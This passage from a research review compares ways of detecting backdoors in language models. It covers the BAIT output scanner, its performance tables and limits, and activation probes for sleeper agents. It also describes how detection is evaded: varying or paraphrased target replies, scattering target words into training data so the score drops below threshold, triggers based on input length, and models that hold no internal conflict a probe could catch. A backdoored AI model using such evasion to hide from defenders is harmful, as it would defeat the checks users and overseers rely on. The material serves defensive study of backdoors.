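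BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, and its scan time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, not on the trigger. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. BAIT's average AUC across the main tests was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* credits BAIT with winning the programme's two rounds on large language models.

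In principle, BAIT should work equally well for a style, a topic or a date, but the main tests don't show this because their triggers were words and sentences. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT did not flag backdoors that depend on the length of the input.

### When the reply is not fixed

BAIT depends on the target staying the same from prompt to prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* explains that BAIT identifies a target by finding a sequence that the model continues consistently across prompts. A model that writes insecure code produces a different program for each request, and a model biased against a politician words its criticism differently each time. Many of the semantic and contextual backdoors described earlier have targets that vary in this way, so BAIT would miss them even if their triggers posed no difficulty.

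Shen and colleagues tested a milder version by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one reply. With 10% of the data poisoned, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both below the threshold, but the backdoors worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models. They also scattered words from the target through ordinary replies to teach the model not to continue the sequence. This lowered the score to just below 0.9 once the attacker had altered 40% of the training data, by which point the model's score on ordinary tasks had dropped by a third. Each result comes from a single model.

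Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, whose fixed reply should suit it well.

| Model family | BAIT | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Unfinished after 24 hours | 0.83 |

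The BAIT figures don't fit the stated numbers of models, which were 6, 12 and 12 for the first three families. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each family's total may include an extra model. The gaps on Phi-4-mini and Llama are small enough to come from one or two models.

A bigger problem is that BAIT often found a string with a higher score than the true reply. Stock phrases are predictable in clean models too. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious, and a harmless-looking target might get past it. They attribute the running time to vocabulary size, but that can't fully explain it, because Shen and colleagues scanned the much larger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes. Differences in hardware, or in how many candidates the scan dropped early, may also have mattered.

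### Probes that read the model's activations

A probe works while the model is running and tries to detect when the backdoor is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known example, which MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues. They wrote a few pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They took the model's activations $h_\ell$ at the last token, in layer $\ell$, and subtracted the average for one answer from the average for the other:

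$$u_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\, h_\ell(x^{\text{yes}}) - \operatorname{mean}\, h_\ell(x^{\text{no}})$$

The score of a new prompt $x$ is $\langle h_\ell(x), u_\ell \rangle$, which is high when the prompt's activations point in the direction of $u_\ell$. Although the dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99, according to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026). The probe needs almost no computation beyond running the model.

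Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. This is a strong objection to scanning a model with probes before release, because a probe has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives. The objection is weaker once the model is in use, because users may supply those prompts. Rare triggers are still hard to detect then, because false alarms can far outnumber real detections, as they do for a judge that checks sampled replies.

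These sleeper agents also had fixed-string triggers and obviously harmful behaviour. A probe for signs of danger might work for a topic trigger that leads to sabotage but fail for a string that leads to slightly biased answers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* describes a central assumption of such detectors, that a deceptive model internally represents a conflict between its real and stated aims. A model trained to treat its biased answers as correct might have no such conflict.

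Later work has extended probes to other kinds of deception, with mixed results. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. However, *AgentDecept* (2026) cites tests in which probe performance varied with the setting and the type of lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that earlier probes covered only a narrow class of deception, and that probes did better than monitors that read only the model's text in some comparisons and worse in others.

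### A verdict doesn't tell you when

A recovered trigger is also evidence that an alarm is correct, because anyone can add it to a prompt and watch the behaviour change. A detector that gives only a verdict doesn't allow this check. If one classifier in a thousand has a backdoor and CLIBE wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones, about 30 of every 31 alarms are false. One graphics card could scan a thousand two-label classifiers in less than five days, but someone would then have to investigate about 31 alarms.

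A company that has already used a flagged model needs to know which of its past decisions to review, and neither CLIBE's entropy nor BAIT's score identifies them. If the company has kept its logs, it can search them for the reply BAIT recovered and compare the prompts that produced it. If the reply never appears, the backdoor may not have been triggered yet, and the company still won't know what would trigger it.
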